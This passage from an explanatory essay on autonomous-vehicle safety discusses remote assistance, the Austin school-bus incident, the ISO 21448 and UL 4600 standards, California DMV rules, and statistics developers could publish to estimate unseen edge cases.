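4. Training, qualification and monitoring have to keep dangerous mistakes by assistants rare, because the car often can't tell that an answer is wrong.

If each condition held in 95% of unfamiliar situations, independently of the others, all four would hold in only 81%.

A remote assistant may need tens of seconds to understand a scene, and at 40 mph a car travels nearly 1,200 feet in 20 seconds. Koopman (2026), in *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*, therefore has the car detect the edge case and reduce the danger before it calls for help. But stopping to reduce the danger is not always safe, for example in a freeway lane or in front of an ambulance. The Cruise car's first stop was sensible, but the car then did further harm by moving again without establishing where the pedestrian was.

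Many cars may also need help at once. During San Francisco's power cut in December 2025, Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, according to the California State Assembly. City dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. Suppose 3,000 cars each need help once an hour and each request takes an assistant one minute to answer. Fifty assistants could just keep up if the requests arrived evenly. If half the cars needed help at the same moment, the last would wait half an hour.

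### The wrong answer in Austin

In Austin on 12 January 2026, a remote assistant wrongly answered "No" to a Waymo car's question about a school bus's signals, in conditions that should have been favourable. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, it was clear daylight, and the bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The Waymo car, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop. Four others passed the bus before the assistant replied. The Waymo car then passed it too, followed by one more vehicle, and none of them crashed.

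The car had requested help when it should have, and because it had already stopped, the assistant had time to respond. Either the assistant lacked a clear enough view or made a mistake despite having one. The preliminary account does not describe what the assistant could see, and the NTSB has not yet determined the cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

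Whatever the cause, one wrong word was enough to override a safe decision. A wrong "no" could have killed a child, while a wrong "yes" would have made the car wait briefly. A developer could therefore require two assistants to answer "no" separately before a car passes a possible school bus. If each were wrong once in 100 times and their errors were independent, both would be wrong once in 10,000 times. The benefit would be much smaller if both were looking at the same poor image.

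### What the standards ask for

ISO 21448 directs developers to reduce the unknown hazardous scenarios until no unreasonable risk remains. Koopman and Widen note that the standard presumes developers can make their specifications complete enough before launch. A 2019 version added a section on monitoring cars in the field. But Koopman and Wagner warn that with a heavy tail, finding enough unknown hazards to be confident may be too expensive, even if all the evidence about known hazards looks good.

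UL 4600, a safety standard written for autonomous vehicles, requires a safety case that covers the whole vehicle. It strongly recommends adding up the risks from all hazards instead of judging each one separately, and it lists many unusual conditions to consider. It also defines the performance indicators that Koopman and Wagner want developers to monitor after release.

Neither ISO 21448 nor UL 4600 sets a numerical limit in its definition of safety. ISO 21448 uses the definition from ISO 26262, which relies on society's moral judgement of what risk is unacceptable, and UL 4600 leaves the acceptable level to the safety case. A developer could fill part of this gap by including a claim about unseen kinds of failure in its safety case, such as "the fleet meets a new kind no more than once per 40,000 miles", and checking the claim against its log every month.

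### What California can do

California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, part of the rules adopted in April 2026, requires a company to submit a safety case before it offers driverless service to the public. The DMV may consult outside experts and must be satisfied that the cars pose no unreasonable risk. For ordinary cars, the company must also complete 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and then another 50,000 without one, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

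Driving this distance can reveal common problems but provides almost no information about rare ones. A fleet that meets one edge case per 10,000 miles would meet about five in 50,000 miles. A car with 100 times the human rate of fatal crashes would still have about a 90% chance of driving that far without one.

The DMV's new powers over services that have already launched are more useful. Previously, it could only suspend or revoke a permit. Now it can also limit the number of cars, restrict the places, roads, weather and hours in which they operate, or require a person in the car. If it finds an imminent hazard, it can impose these restrictions immediately, as it did when it barred Waymo from freeways. The DMV can therefore act on Koopman and Widen's objection without giving up the benefits of the rest of the service.

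A company also needs approval to add a new area or type of road, or to raise the top speed by more than 15 mph. For ordinary cars, it must first submit an updated safety case and test for at least 25,000 miles. These rules make release more gradual, but 25,000 miles is again far too few to measure the risk of death.

Since July 2026, police have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law. The company must send it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. The notice carries no specified penalty, but it creates a record of violations that cause no crash, such as illegally passing a school bus. The DMV can also ask a company to identify all incidents of a given type, along with the software version involved and any repairs. The DMV could use that power to check whether a known type of failure has come back, but it can't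 request incidents of a type that nobody has identified.

### Figures a developer could publish

An outsider could estimate the unseen share from a short table of counts, without access to any video or software. The developer would need to publish these counts separately for each city and software release.

| Figure | Use | Public now? |
|---|---|---|
| Rider-only miles | Turns counts into rates | Waymo publishes them by area, but combines releases |
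| Total encounters, and the number of kinds recorded once, twice, three times and so on | Gives the unseen share, the rate of new kinds and Chao's minimum | Apparently not |
| The rule for grouping encounters, with a short description of each kind | Shows how much the estimates depend on grouping | Only for the few kinds described in recalls |
| Failures that people found in randomly chosen drives, and how many the automatic filters had missed | Shows how many encounters go unnoticed | Apparently not |
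| Recurrences after each repair | Shows whether repairs work | Partly, through recalls and investigations |
| Requests for remote assistance, and wrong answers | Tests the protection against unfamiliar situations | Apparently not |

Outsiders already have the federal crash reports. California's rules also require companies with driverless service to send the DMV quarterly reports of their mileage and of cars that got stuck in traffic and needed a person to drive them away. The rules do not require anyone to publish those reports. According to the California State Assembly, they also do not require reports of hard braking once a service has moved beyond testing, so one possible source of data on near misses disappears when the fleet grows.

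If a company published only its number of singletons, it could look safer by reviewing its recordings less carefully, since it would find fewer kinds of failure, or by merging different failures into one kind. An independent auditor could check for both by having people watch a random sample of drives and by regrouping a random sample of encounters. At one encounter per 10,000 miles, people would have to watch 300,000 miles of driving to find about 30. At 25 mph, that would take 12,000 hours, or about six people working full-time for a year, which a company running thousands of robotaxis could afford.
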